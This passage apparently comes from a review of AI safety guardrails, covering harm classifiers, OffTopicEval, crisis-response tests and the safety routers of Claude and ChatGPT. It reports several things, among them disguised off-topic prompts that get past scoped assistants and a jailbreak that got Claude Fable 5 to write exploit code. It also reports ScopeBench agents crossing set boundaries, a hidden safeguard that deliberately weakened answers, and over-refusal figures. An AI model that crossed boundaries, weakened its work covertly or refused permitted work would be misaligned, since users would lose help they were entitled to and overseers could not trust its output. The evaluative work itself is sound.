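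Mo and colleagues trained guardrails on seven of GuardZoo's nine sources and tested them on the other two, ToxicChat and OpenAI's moderation dataset. The table shows F1 for detecting unsafe conversations and average F1 across the harm categories.

| Guardrail | Unsafe F1, familiar sources | Unsafe F1, new sources | Category F1, familiar sources | Category F1, new sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.3 | 36.9 | 70.5 | 19.2 |
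| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 90.5 | 66.1 | 68.8 | 28.9 |
| RouteGuard-8B | 91.5 | 66.3 | 71.0 | 30.4 |

F1 would have fallen somewhat anyway, because unsafe conversations are rarer in the new sources. Mo and colleagues don't report recall, but their accuracy and F1 figures imply that Qwen3Guard caught at least 84% of unsafe conversations from familiar sources and at most 37% from new ones. Its accuracy fell only from 89.0% to 81.5%, because most of the new conversations were safe and it classified nearly all of those as safe.

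By the same calculation, Llama Guard 3 caught about 17% more unsafe conversations from the new sources than RouteGuard. RouteGuard had a slightly higher F1 because it raised fewer false alarms. Mo and colleagues acknowledge that their test does not cover new types of threat.

Islam and Surdeanu also trained LEG on one dataset at a time and tested it on others. When trained on Aegis 2.0, the largest version had an F1 of 87.5 on Aegis 2.0, 79.0 on WildGuardMix and 70.0 on ToxicChat. When trained on WildGuardMix, it scored 87.7 on WildGuardMix, 81.6 on Aegis 2.0 and 61.7 on ToxicChat. The 81.6 may be inflated, because about 10% of the Aegis 2.0 test prompts share at least 90% of their words with a WildGuardMix training prompt.

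The false alarm rate varied even more with the training data. This version of LEG flagged 1.6% of XSTest's harmless questions, such as how to kill a Python process, after training on WildGuardMix and 22.0% after training on Aegis 2.0. An operator who measured over-refusal on one kind of traffic could badly misjudge it on another.

Guardrails can also perform poorly on harms that online platforms already name in their policies. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested guardrails on categories taken from such policies. For Instagram's policies, the guardrails' average F1 was 0.715 on hate speech but 0.273 on identity misrepresentation. Many safety datasets contain far more hate speech than impersonation.

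### Classifiers that read a written policy

RouteGuard's developers can add a new kind of harm by training one new expert and updating the router with a 20% sample of the data from all areas. The other experts stay unchanged, but the developers still need examples of the new harm. A classifier that takes a written policy as input needs only a new paragraph in that policy, much like the models that take a list of intents.

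OpenAI released two such models in October 2025. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes them as reasoning models that interpret a developer's policy each time they classify a message. In *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the larger model had a "multi-policy accuracy" of 46.3%, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5 with reasoning. This measure is strict because the model read several policies at once and got credit only if its answers for all of them were right. If there were ten policies and errors were independent, a model with about 93% accuracy on each would get a similar score.

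The larger model had F1 scores of 82.9 on OpenAI's moderation dataset and 79.3 on ToxicChat. OpenAI tested it with its own safety policies on the first and a short prompt adapted from them on the second, so neither score measures performance on an unfamiliar kind of policy. OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can still do better, particularly on complex risks.

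Running a large reasoning model on every message is slow and expensive, so OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to choose which content its internal version examines. This approach has the same weakness as the hybrid intent detectors, since a small classifier may confidently pass an unfamiliar harm.

*DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) tests transfer to new rules more directly. Its 40,000 training policies are built from about 5,000 rules, such as "Do not give discounts". Its separate test set has 543 conversations and uses rules that don't appear in the training data. The 8-billion-parameter DynaGuard model had an F1 of 73.1 on this test, compared with 70.1 for GPT-4o mini and 13.1 for Llama Guard 3.

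The test was hard for Llama Guard because the researchers gave it a single custom category called "Policy Violations", half the policies had ten or more rules, and some rules required counting. Qwen3-8B, the general model behind DynaGuard, scored 60.7 without guardrail training. Training on a fixed list of harms may make a model worse at following other rules, but this comparison can't show whether it does because Llama Guard started from a different model.

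Hoover and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, on different data. The WildGuard test covers conventional harms, while DynaBench is their own test of other rules.

| Training data | F1 on WildGuard | F1 on DynaBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0 | 26.7 |
| Safety examples | 79.6 | 33.3 |
| Policies without a harm taxonomy | 68.0 | 75.4 |
| Both, with twice as many fine-tuning examples | 74.5 | 71.8 |

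Training on the policies alone raised F1 on conventional harms by 27 points, although the researchers had deliberately left harm taxonomies out of those policies. Learning to follow rules therefore helps a good deal with harms that the training didn't target, though adding safety examples raised F1 by another 11.6 points. The policies still overlapped somewhat with conventional harms, since they included rules such as "Avoid references to warfare".

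Models that take a policy as input are also getting faster. *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026) announced PolicyLM-1.7B in October 2026. This decision model reads a policy and scores each category from 0 to 1 in one pass, quickly enough for live chat. The announcement gives no accuracy figures, so it doesn't show how well the model handles new policies.

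*PolicyLM-1B*, a page from the model host Baseten, describes a smaller version with two modes. One scores the Aegis 2.0 categories and gives an overall "Prompt harmful" score, and the other scores categories that the operator types in. The overall score could be high for a harm that fits none of the categories if the model learned that score separately, but it adds no protection against such a harm if it only combines the category scores.

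### The policy still has to name the harm

All these classifiers can apply a rule soon after somebody writes it, but somebody has to notice the harm first. In *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, a report on a meeting of more than 45 AI specialists, François, Péran and colleagues (2025) say that new uses and risks appear so quickly that safety tools are hard to keep up to date. Their five research priorities include "future-proof content filters" and expanded harm taxonomies.

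*OOD-MMSafe* (2026) tested assistants that handle images and text, rather than guardrails, on requests with no malicious intent but dangerous consequences. Giving an assistant a safety policy for the relevant hazard category typically cut its rate of failing to identify the risk by at least 20%. The rate fell by 64.8% for InternVL-3.5-38B, and Gemma-3-12B failed only 2.9% of the time with the policy. The assistants could often recognise the danger once told what kind to look for, but in live traffic an operator would have to know the hazard in advance to supply the right policy.

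An operator could add a rule against "anything else that could cause serious harm", which would at least remove the instruction to treat unlisted harms as safe. But the rule would have the weaknesses of any catch-all category, and it is vague enough that it could cause many refusals, so the operator would need to test it on harmless traffic.

### Harm in a model's activations

Another approach is to look for signs of harm inside the assistant's own model. As the model processes a message, each layer produces activations, which are numbers that the next layer uses. A probe is a small classifier that takes these activations as input.

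In *Safety Beyond the Interface*, Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) trained probes on the 4,096 activations that the last layer of LLaMA-3.1-8B produces at the end of a prompt. Each probe has 12.6 million parameters and runs in under a millisecond. It outputs only "harmful" or "benign", so it needs no list of categories when it runs.

The probes had F1 scores of 99.1 on WildJailbreak, 82.7 on BeaverTails and 83.5 on Aegis 2.0. Khatri and colleagues trained a separate probe for each dataset and don't report testing any probe on a dataset it wasn't trained on. Training on one dataset and testing on the other two would be an easy first check. The WildJailbreak score also covers only plainly worded prompts, because Khatri and colleagues left out the dataset's adversarial ones.

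They compare their probe's Aegis 2.0 score with WildGuard's 81.9, but WildGuard had not trained on that dataset. Ghosh and colleagues' classifier, which was trained on it, scored 86.8. The probe takes much less compute to run, but the evidence doesn't show that activations reveal harms a text classifier would miss.

Activation detectors can also raise false alarms on legitimate requests about dangerous topics, as the tests in *The Entanglement Wall* showed.

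Li and Zhan (2026), in *Safe Responses Matter*, try to reduce such false alarms by predicting whether the assistant's answer will be harmful. Their system, OutGuard, bases this prediction on activations from a model that handles images and text. If the model is about to refuse a dangerous request or answer it with a warning, OutGuard should let it continue. Li and Zhan report less over-refusal on familiar and out-of-distribution test sets. OutGuard has no harm taxonomy, but it learns from answers that other language models have labelled for toxicity. If those models label a new kind of harm as safe, OutGuard will learn to do the same.

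## Tests of whole assistants: off-topic requests and hidden distress

OutGuard predicts the assistant's answer, while other researchers let the assistant reply and then judge what it wrote. This tests the combined effect of the model's training, its instructions and the earlier conversation. Some tests send off-topic questions to single-purpose assistants, and others give general assistants an everyday task from a user in distress.

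### Exam questions for a banking assistant

In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2026) wrote system prompts for 21 single-purpose assistants, including a banking helper, a travel booker and a medical appointment scheduler. Each prompt lists what the assistant may and must not do, and gives a fallback reply for everything else. They built the assistants on 20 open-weight models and six commercial ones.

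Each assistant received 50 permitted questions, which GPT-5 wrote and three people checked. It also received 3,351 plain off-topic questions from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions on subjects such as physics and prehistory. A language model then reworded each of these to look like part of the assistant's usual work. The disguised versions ask for the same information, so the assistant should refuse them too. The table gives some of the English results, with rates in per cent.

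| Model | Permitted questions accepted | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised questions refused | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8 | 95.1 | 95.2 | 97.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8 | 99.9 | 99.2 | 97.1 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1 | 98.4 | 63.4 | 89.0 |
| Mistral 24B | 73.1 | 99.9 | 76.4 | 80.0 |
| Qwen-3 235B | 99.1 | 99.3 | 28.7 | 77.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9 | 7.9 | 78.0 | 60.1 |
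| Llama-3.3 70B | 99.6 | 69.7 | 4.2 | 53.9 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 99.5 | 25.5 | 1.6 | 23.8 |

According to the paper's introduction, models missed an average of 12% of plain off-topic questions and 71% of disguised ones. The 12% matches the average for only three of the models, Llama-3.3 70B, Qwen-3 235B and Gemma-3 27B, which refused 87.8% of plain questions and 17.0% of disguised ones. The 71% appears to be a mistake, because it matches the 70.7-percentage-point difference between those refusal rates, while the three models missed 83% of disguised questions. Across the 12 open-weight models in the main comparison, the average miss rates were 30% for plain questions and 74% for disguised ones.

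Missing 30% of the plain questions is a poor result, because a physics exam question has nothing to do with banking. The test has no near out-of-scope questions, such as one about a loan that the bank doesn't offer. Some of the misses may be reasonable, though. A small language model checked that each question was off-topic by comparing it with the system prompt of one randomly chosen assistant, but all 21 assistants then received it. MMLU includes questions on law and clinical knowledge, which may not be clearly off-topic for a legal or healthcare assistant.

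The newest models in the study date from August 2025. Two commercial models already scored above 97 then, so the best current models probably do well on this test. Cheaper models may not, given how often Claude Haiku 5.5 missed unsupported requests in Laskar and colleagues' contact-centre tests.

### The operational safety score

Lei and colleagues use the term operational safety for a model's ability to accept permitted questions and refuse others when it has a specific purpose. The term has other meanings, and *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) uses it for unintended harm during ordinary use, such as a coding assistant breaking the software it was asked to fix. In OffTopicEval, the score is the harmonic mean of the acceptance rate A and the refusal rate R,

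OS = 2AR / (A + R),

where R is the average of the refusal rates for plain and disguised questions. For Llama-3.3 70B, R is (69.73 + 4.21)/2 = 36.97, so the score is

2 × 99.62 × 36.97 / (99.62 + 36.97) = 53.9.

The ordinary average of A and R would be 68.3. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower rate, and it is zero for an assistant that accepts everything or refuses everything.

A model can still score higher than one an operator would prefer. Suppose a bank's assistant receives 10,000 messages, of which 9,500 are permitted and 500 are plain off-topic questions. At the rates in the table, Mistral 24B would refuse about 2,550 permitted messages and Qwen-3 235B about 90. Mistral would answer at most one off-topic question and Qwen three or four. Mistral still has the higher score, because disguised questions make up a quarter of it however rarely users send them.

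Some published scores for languages other than English don't match the formula. Gemma-3 27B's published score in Chinese is 22.3, but the formula gives 45.1 from its acceptance and refusal rates, so the rates are a better guide than the scores. Most models refused disguised questions more often in Chinese and Hindi than in English, but some also refused permitted questions more often. Mistral 24B accepted only 49% of permitted questions in Hindi.

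### Reasoning modes and reminders

Some models can write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Lei and colleagues compared seven sizes of Qwen-3 with and without this step.

| Qwen-3 size | Score without reasoning | Score with reasoning | Separately trained reasoning version? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32B | 71.6 | 34.2 | No |
| 30B | 65.1 | 88.6 | Yes |
| 14B | 71.9 | 49.4 | No |
| 8B | 79.3 | 42.1 | No |
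| 4B | 50.9 | 78.7 | Yes |
| 1.7B | 17.4 | 3.8 | No |
| 0.6B | 30.8 | 12.3 | No |

The researchers conclude that reasoning makes models more vulnerable, probably because a model can reason its way to accepting a disguised question. But the 30B and 4B models improved a great deal with reasoning. According to the study's list of models, only these two sizes had separate reasoning and non-reasoning versions. At the other five sizes, the researchers used the same model in both modes, and reasoning lowered the score every time. This suggests that how a model was trained to reason matters more than whether it reasons.

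The researchers also tried adding a reminder after each user message. In one version, they told the model to set the message aside, return to the system prompt and then decide whether to respond. In the other, they told it to first reduce the message to its simplest form, which should reveal a disguised request.

| Model | Score, no reminder | Score, restated query | Score, return to system prompt | Permitted questions accepted, return to system prompt |
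|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B | 53.9 | 77.3 | 95.0 | 98.3% |
| Qwen-3 30B | 65.1 | 83.2 | 91.9 | 86.2% |
| Phi-4 15B | 70.3 | 88.6 | 86.8 | 84.4% |
| GPT-5 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 91.9 | 98.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 79.9 | 83.6 | 71.4 | 56.6% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 63.8 | 57.5 | 51.2 | 37.1% |

Llama's 41-point gain is large for a few added sentences. But the reminder made Gemini Flash-Lite and Gemma refuse so many permitted questions that their scores fell, so a developer would have to test it on each model. With both reminders, the model must also begin by saying yes or no to whether it will respond. Part of the improvement may come from requiring that decision, which in effect makes the assistant its own off-topic classifier.

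Fine-tuning did worse than either reminder. Lei and colleagues trained Qwen-3 4B on 2,000 permitted and off-topic questions, and its refusal rate for plain off-topic questions fell from 59.6% to 2.9%. The training may have taught the model to ignore its system prompt, because they took the example answers to permitted questions from the same model running without one.

An operator can enforce an assistant's scope without relying on the assistant itself. A separate off-topic detector can check the message first, and domain certification limits which answers get through, however the question is worded.

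### Does a harmless answer signal weak safety?

Lei and colleagues argue that an assistant that answers a forbidden but harmless question "has fundamentally lost control". They take this as a sign that its other safety guardrails may fail too. But they tested no harmful requests, so their results can't show whether the models that answer exam questions also give dangerous help.

The effect of the system prompt is evidence against a close link. Llama-3.3 70B refused 18% of plain off-topic questions with only the opening paragraph of each prompt, 85% with the first six of eight paragraphs, and 71% with the full prompt. In the banking helper's prompt, the first six paragraphs include a list of forbidden behaviour, rules against manipulation and the fallback reply. Llama's training was the same throughout, so a low refusal rate may only mean that the developer described the scope badly.

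Claude 3.5 Haiku's results don't fit the claim well either. It answered 92% of plain off-topic questions but only 22% of disguised ones. A model that had lost control should have answered more of the disguised questions, since those were meant to mislead it. Haiku may have answered plain questions, such as one about physics, because nothing in them called for a refusal, and declined most of the disguised ones because they resembled manipulation.

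The best evidence for the claim comes from a two-turn experiment with a human resources assistant. The researchers first sent a disguised question that the model was known to answer, then another off-topic question, either plain or disguised. Llama's refusal rate fell from 99.6% to 53.0% on plain questions and from 68.9% to 2.8% on disguised ones. Mistral 24B still refused 99% of plain questions, but its refusal rate on disguised ones fell from 93% to 29%. One successful disguise made the next much more likely to work. However, several models also refused less often after a permitted question, so part of the drop may come from having any earlier exchange. The experiment also used only harmless second questions.

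Many of the failures have a simpler explanation. Safety training teaches models to refuse requests that could hurt someone, and no one is hurt when a bank's assistant simplifies a fraction. A model could learn to refuse harmful requests very reliably and still answer off-topic ones.

To test the claim directly, researchers would have to send harmful and harmless off-topic messages to the same assistants and check whether failures on one kind predict failures on the other. The benchmark GQR-Bench has suitable data. Šléher and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Prompt Engineering on Small Language Models for Guarded Query Routing*, use it to test routers that send questions to a law, finance or healthcare model and reject everything else. Five of GQR-Bench's seven sets of messages to reject are unsafe or adversarial, and the other two are harmless questions on unsupported topics. The researchers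 combine acceptance and rejection in a harmonic mean but report the unsafe sets separately, which is useful because a single average could hide the failures of a router that rejects web trivia but accepts abusive messages.

Going out of scope can be dangerous when an assistant takes actions instead of answering questions. *ScopeBench* (2026) gives AI agents tasks that they can complete only by crossing a set boundary. The agents crossed it in an estimated 13% to 66% of runs, depending on the model. Capability doesn't reliably predict this behaviour, since models with very similar capability scores differed significantly in how often they crossed the boundary. These rates are an upper limit for tasks that can also be completed within the boundary.

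### Ordinary tasks for users in a crisis

A banking assistant can check whether a question is within its scope, but a general assistant can't detect a mental health crisis this way when the user asks for help with an ordinary task, such as writing a letter. *Announcing Transluce's Mental Health Evaluation* (Transluce, 2026) describes the largest independent test so far of how assistants respond to users in crisis. Transluce is a nonprofit that studies the behaviour of AI models.

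Transluce created 157 simulated users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, many of them deliberately difficult cases. These users held more than 50,000 conversations with 77 model versions that eight developers released between May 2024 and July 2026. Automated judges checked the conversations for 14 behaviours that Transluce had defined with more than 30 clinical experts. To make the simulated users more realistic, OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymised information about how people talk to ChatGPT and Claude about mental health.

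Newer models did much better than older ones on obvious crises. They almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they more often helped the user reach human support. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5.

Many of the remaining problems arose when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task. Recent models were still willing to help with creative writing about suicide when details suggested that the user was writing about themselves. Some also helped users write farewell notes to loved ones, and Transluce counts this help among the "few remaining instances" of practical help with preparing for death. Axios, in *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (2026), is harsher, saying that most models were too willing to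 help with creative writing, farewell notes and similar tasks even when the user's distress should have been apparent. Transluce's account suggests that helping with the creative writing is the more common failure in recent models, though it calls that behaviour a grey area because people write about suicide for many reasons.

A reply can contain both support and harm. Axios reports that models increasingly urge users to seek help while still supplying what they asked for. This is better than supplying it without expressing concern, as older models often did. But a test that checks only for a crisis line would pass a reply that also contains a farewell note.

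*AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports on research for TIME which found that chatbots are good at spotting distress but frequently fail to refer users to help.

### The same remarks, together or spread out

Transluce's simulated users differed in many ways, so its results can't isolate the effect of how a user reveals distress. Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested that effect in a controlled experiment, reported in *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*. They scripted a conversation in which a user asks for help with everyday tasks, such as replying to a friend or making dinner from a few ingredients, and added five remarks that suggest depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. In one depression scenario, the user mentions poor sleep, poor appetite, low motivation, difficulty concentrating and withdrawal from others.

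In half of these conversations, all five remarks came in the user's 21st message. In the other half, they came one at a time, in messages 1, 6, 11, 16 and 21. The researchers scored the reply to message 21, by which point the assistant had received the same information in both cases.

They designed the scenarios with three community mental health support workers in London, two of whom set the standard for a good reply. For the mildest signs of depression, the assistant only had to suggest gently that the user might want support, and could still finish the task. For the most serious signs of psychosis or abuse, it had to put the user's safety before the task. The table gives the percentage of replies that met the standard and the percentage that suggested any support.

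| Model | Met the standard, remarks together | Met the standard, remarks spread out | Suggested support, together | Suggested support, spread out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97 | 87 | 100 | 99 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68 | 59 | 100 | 91 |
| GPT-5.5 | 59 | 3 | 100 | 71 |
| Grok 4.3 | 41 | 3 | 96 | 31 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39 | 6 | 100 | 68 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26 | 4 | 94 | 57 |

Grok 4.3 did not even acknowledge the distress in 57% of replies when the remarks were spread out, compared with 1% when they came together. The support workers expected nearly the same response in both cases. Only one asked for a weaker response to the spread-out remarks, and only in one of the nine scenarios.

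Peart and colleagues had edited the combined remarks to read as a single message, so they repeated the test with the original wording. The effect held in all six models. However, they scored only one reply per conversation. An assistant that suggested support after the third remark and did not repeat the suggestion later would count as failing, so the figures may overstate how often users got no help.

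They also ran the models through a developer interface, with reasoning turned off and without the safety classifiers that a consumer app may add. Those additions may not help much. Transluce compared the two settings and found that, apart from banners listing sources of help, models in consumer apps were not generally safer.

Peart and colleagues suggest that the difference between developers may come from what they tell their models to prioritise, but their data can't confirm this. Anthropic's guidelines ask Claude to volunteer information that a user would want and to protect the user's interests, while OpenAI's Model Spec says that assumptions about what users value must never override what they asked for.

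### Why a message detector has nothing to flag

A request for help with a letter is familiar in topic and style, and any general assistant supports that intent. OpenMax, T3 and the distance-based intent detectors would accept it, which is correct by their own standard. A harm taxonomy with a self-harm category doesn't solve the problem if the classifier reads one message at a time, because "not sleeping well" doesn't mention self-harm.

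Earlier remarks can greatly raise the estimated risk. Suppose 1 user in 500 is at serious risk, and each of five remarks is four times as common among those users as among everyone else. After one remark, the probability of serious risk is 4/(4 + 499), or 0.8%. After all five, it is 1,024/(1,024 + 499), or 67%, if the remarks are independent. The true figure would be lower because signs of distress overlap, as when people who sleep badly also eat badly. A guardrail that judges each message separately would never estimate the risk at more than 0.8%, and a threshold low enough to catch those messages would flag everyone who mentions a bad night's sleep.

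A detector could read the whole conversation instead, but that doesn't guarantee that it will connect the remarks. The models in Peart and colleagues' experiment received the entire conversation. Gathering the user's messages into one text may work better. In an experiment on suicide risk that Peart and colleagues review, Liu and colleagues gave three assistants the same messages in different forms. The assistants intervened appropriately in 41.7% of cases when given the messages separately, 50.0% when given them as a five-turn conversation and 87.5% when given them in a single prompt. The single prompt also told them to consider every statement, which may account for some of the gain. A safety router could do the same in the background by periodically sending a summary of the user's remarks to a classifier, but this would require extra computation and closer monitoring of private conversations.

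Indirect signs are harder to recognise even within one message. In another evaluation that Peart and colleagues cite, DeepSeek-R1 responded appropriately to 96.1% of explicit expressions of suicidal thoughts but only 51.9% of implicit ones. *Between Help and Harm* (2025) tested language models on several categories of crisis and also found weaknesses in how they handled indirect or ambiguous signs of risk.

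Hidden risk also occurs outside mental health. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) uses SAGE-Eval, a test built from 104 safety facts, one of which is that children under two should not eat uncut cherry tomatoes. A parent who asks for help with a toddler's lunch may not know this. The request has a familiar intent and no malice, so neither an off-topic detector nor a classifier of harmful requests should stop it. Refusing would also be wrong, because the parent would still not know about the danger. The assistant has to help with the lunch and mention that the tomatoes need cutting.

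## What deployed safety routers show

A deployed safety router has to respond within seconds, usually without knowing who is writing or why. Anthropic and OpenAI both run such routers. Claude passes a possibly dangerous request to a less capable model, while ChatGPT was built to pass messages from a user in distress to a model that reasons for longer.

### How Claude handles a flagged request

Several Claude models have safety classifiers that can stop a request before the model answers or partway through the answer. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains what happens next when a developer's program sends the request through the Claude API. By default, the API returns a refusal with a category label. Developers can also turn on fallbacks, so that the API runs the same request on another model and returns that model's answer.

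| Label | What the request might do | Recommended fallback | Charge for a refusal before any output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| cyber | Help with a cyberattack, for example by writing malware | A less capable Claude model | No |
| bio | Help cause biological harm | A less capable Claude model | Yes |
| frontier_llm | Help build competing AI models | A less capable Claude model | Yes |
| reasoning_extraction | Make the model reproduce its internal reasoning | None, so the refusal stands | Yes |
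| general_harms | Break some other part of the usage policy | Not published | No |
| null | Unstated | Not published | No |

In Claude's system, the route depends on the model as well as the message, because a request can be too risky for one model to answer and acceptable for another. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, Claude Opus 5.5 passes requests about virology or toxicology to Opus 5, but Opus 5 doesn't pass them on, because it is worse at biology and so less useful to someone planning harm. This differs from intent detection in a banking bot, where "transfer money" means the same thing whichever program handles it.

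### "general_harms" and null

A message about self-harm and one about fraud could both receive the catch-all label "general_harms", although they need different responses. A developer who wanted to send only self-harm messages to a person could not do so using this label alone.

A null value means that a classifier refused the request but the refusal doesn't correspond to any named category. The usual explanation is also missing, so the developer has none to show the user. Anthropic describes null as a normal, permanent value and advises developers to check for the refusal itself, since code that checks only for particular categories would miss these cases.

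How the API handles either kind of request depends on the developer's fallback settings. In the default mode, it looks up the model that Anthropic recommends for the category, and the refusal stands if there is none. Anthropic does not publish the full list of recommendations, so developers must check each response to see which model wrote it. Instead of using the default mode, developers can name up to three fallback models, which the API tries in order after any refusal by a classifier. The API then treats a request labelled null the same way as one labelled "cyber", and whether the request gets an answer depends on the fallback model's own safeguards.

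Neither label solves the problem of unforeseen harms, because both apply only after a classifier has flagged the request. A request unlike anything in the classifiers' training data would probably get neither label, and the original model would answer it.

As of September 2026, Anthropic charges for an immediate refusal only in the three categories where it measures few false positives. It doesn't charge for "cyber", "general_harms" or null. Anthropic is evidently less sure of these last three, though the billing rules don't prove that false alarms are common in them.

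### Why one flag affects later messages

After a conversation switches to a second model, the API sends later requests in that conversation straight to that model for about an hour. This is called sticky routing. To do it, the API stores the second model's name and a hash, a short code calculated from the earlier part of the conversation. It doesn't store the messages themselves for this purpose.

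Sticky routing is meant to avoid paying for the same refusal on every turn. Without it, the classifier would probably flag the same request again with each new message, because a developer's program normally resends the whole conversation.

It also means that a false alarm can affect many messages. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 1% of messages, independently, and a user sends 20 messages in one conversation within an hour. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99^20, or 18%. If every message after the first false alarm also goes to the second model, that model answers about 10% of all messages, ten times the classifier's false positive rate. A student whose question about viruses triggers the classifier might then get help with a history essay from the weaker model too.

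When Claude's apps switch a conversation from Opus 5 or 5.5 to another model, the rest of the conversation stays on that model unless the user switches back. The original request may then trigger another switch, so Anthropic suggests editing the message before trying again.

The flagged text may not have been written by the user. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, web search results and notes saved from earlier conversations. An operator that tested a classifier only on typed messages would not know how often it raises false alarms in practice.

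### Claude Fable 5 from June to September 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It was the first publicly available model in the company's most capable tier, and Anthropic had earlier judged models in that tier too dangerous to release. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company deliberately launched it with almost all biology queries blocked, because tests had shown that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. Waiting for a precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months for everyone, including people with no interest in biology.

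Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early figure that the safeguards triggered no fallback in more than 95% of sessions. A fallback rate just under 5% would still be high compared with the share of people likely to be planning serious harm. At that rate, if one session in 1,000 were harmful and the classifiers caught them all, only about one fallback in 50 would be correct.

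Complaints about the filters began almost immediately. Interconnects reported that examples of the filters triggering were spreading online and that they seemed "quite sensitive". *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had just joined Anthropic, calling them "a little too trigger-happy". The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reports that some users had sessions stop in the middle of a task.

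When Fable 5 detected a request related to developing frontier language models, it gave a deliberately weakened answer without telling the user. Researchers made a different complaint about this safeguard, that a tool should either do what they ask or tell them that it won't. Goldman quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, calling the policy "secret sabotage". Anthropic disclosed the safeguard in the model's 319-page safety document and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

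Anthropic apologised within two days and said that flagged requests would visibly switch to Opus 4.8. It explained that people can probe a visible safeguard to find its limits, so the company needs time to make it robust. A hidden safeguard can be narrower and so cause fewer false positives, according to the same explanation (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*).

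This argument has some merit, because every visible refusal shows an attacker which wording failed. But a researcher who received a weakened answer could not tell a false positive from an ordinary mistake by the model, so had no reason to report it. Outsiders would have had to rely on Anthropic's own count of false positives. By September, "frontier_llm" was one of the categories in which the company measured few false positives, even though the safeguard was now visible.

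The cybersecurity classifier became stricter before it became more lenient. Researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak that made Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. The US government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for most of June. It returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked this jailbreak in more than 99% of cases (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). Anthropic admitted that the classifier would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

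Anthropic changed its biology safeguards on 7 August. It rewrote the classifier's constitution, the written rules that separate allowed from blocked content, and described harmless uses in more detail. Experts inside and outside the company commented on the changes. Anthropic then made new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. Questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology now usually reach Fable 5, while those about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5.

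In September, Fable 5.1 replaced Fable 5 as the newest model, and the cybersecurity rules changed again. The table shows what Anthropic reported about each update.

| Update | Harmless requests | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| July, cybersecurity | More false alarms in routine coding | More than 99% of attempts with one known jailbreak blocked |
| August, biology | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks | The classifier "would still generally trigger" |
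| September, cybersecurity | About 60% fewer interventions per session in Claude Code, its programming tool | No critical-severity jailbreak found in testing |

### What the 85% figure measures

A drop in fallbacks shows that the classifier flags fewer requests, but not which ones it stopped flagging. Suppose 1,000 biology requests fell back before the update, 50 of them dangerous, and 150 fall back afterwards, an 85% reduction. If those 150 include all 50 dangerous requests, false alarms have dropped from 950 to 100 and the classifier still catches every dangerous request it caught before. If they include only 20, Fable 5 now answers 30 dangerous requests that would previously have fallen back.

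Anthropic also describes the figure in two ways. The August announcement says that biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products, which would include correct fallbacks. *Made with Fable 5.1* says that the safeguards fire 85% less often on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. The second figure measures over-refusal better, but it leaves out professional researchers, whose harmless work still triggers the classifier.

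Anthropic gives no miss rate for the new classifier. It says only that it verified that the classifier would generally trigger on harmful and dual-use research content, meaning research that could help or hurt people. The miss rate matters more for a narrowed classifier than for the original, because a classifier that blocks nearly all biology has few chances to miss anything. A useful report would give the share of a fixed set of dangerous requests that the classifier caught before and after the change, including requests that involve kinds of danger the rewritten rules don't mention.

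The 60% drop in cybersecurity interventions reflects a policy change as well as better detection. Anthropic now allows Fable 5.1 to look for software vulnerabilities, though not to write code that exploits them. Requests that were correctly flagged under the old policy are now permitted, so interventions would have fallen even if the classifier had not improved.

Some requests are ambiguous however good the classifier is. A vaccine researcher and someone who wants to spread a disease may both ask how to grow the same pathogen. Anthropic responds by collecting information about the person, through verification programmes for life scientists and cybersecurity professionals. Verified users get a version of the model with safeguards designed for their work. Verification avoids the overlap in Fang and colleagues' impossibility result by adding evidence that the message doesn't contain, but it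 leaves out researchers who have not been able to join.

### ChatGPT's router for distress

OpenAI announced its safety router in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* on 2 September 2025. ChatGPT already had a router that chose between fast chat models and slower reasoning models. OpenAI planned for it to also send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, even if the user had selected another model. OpenAI said it would do this because its reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently and are harder to manipulate.

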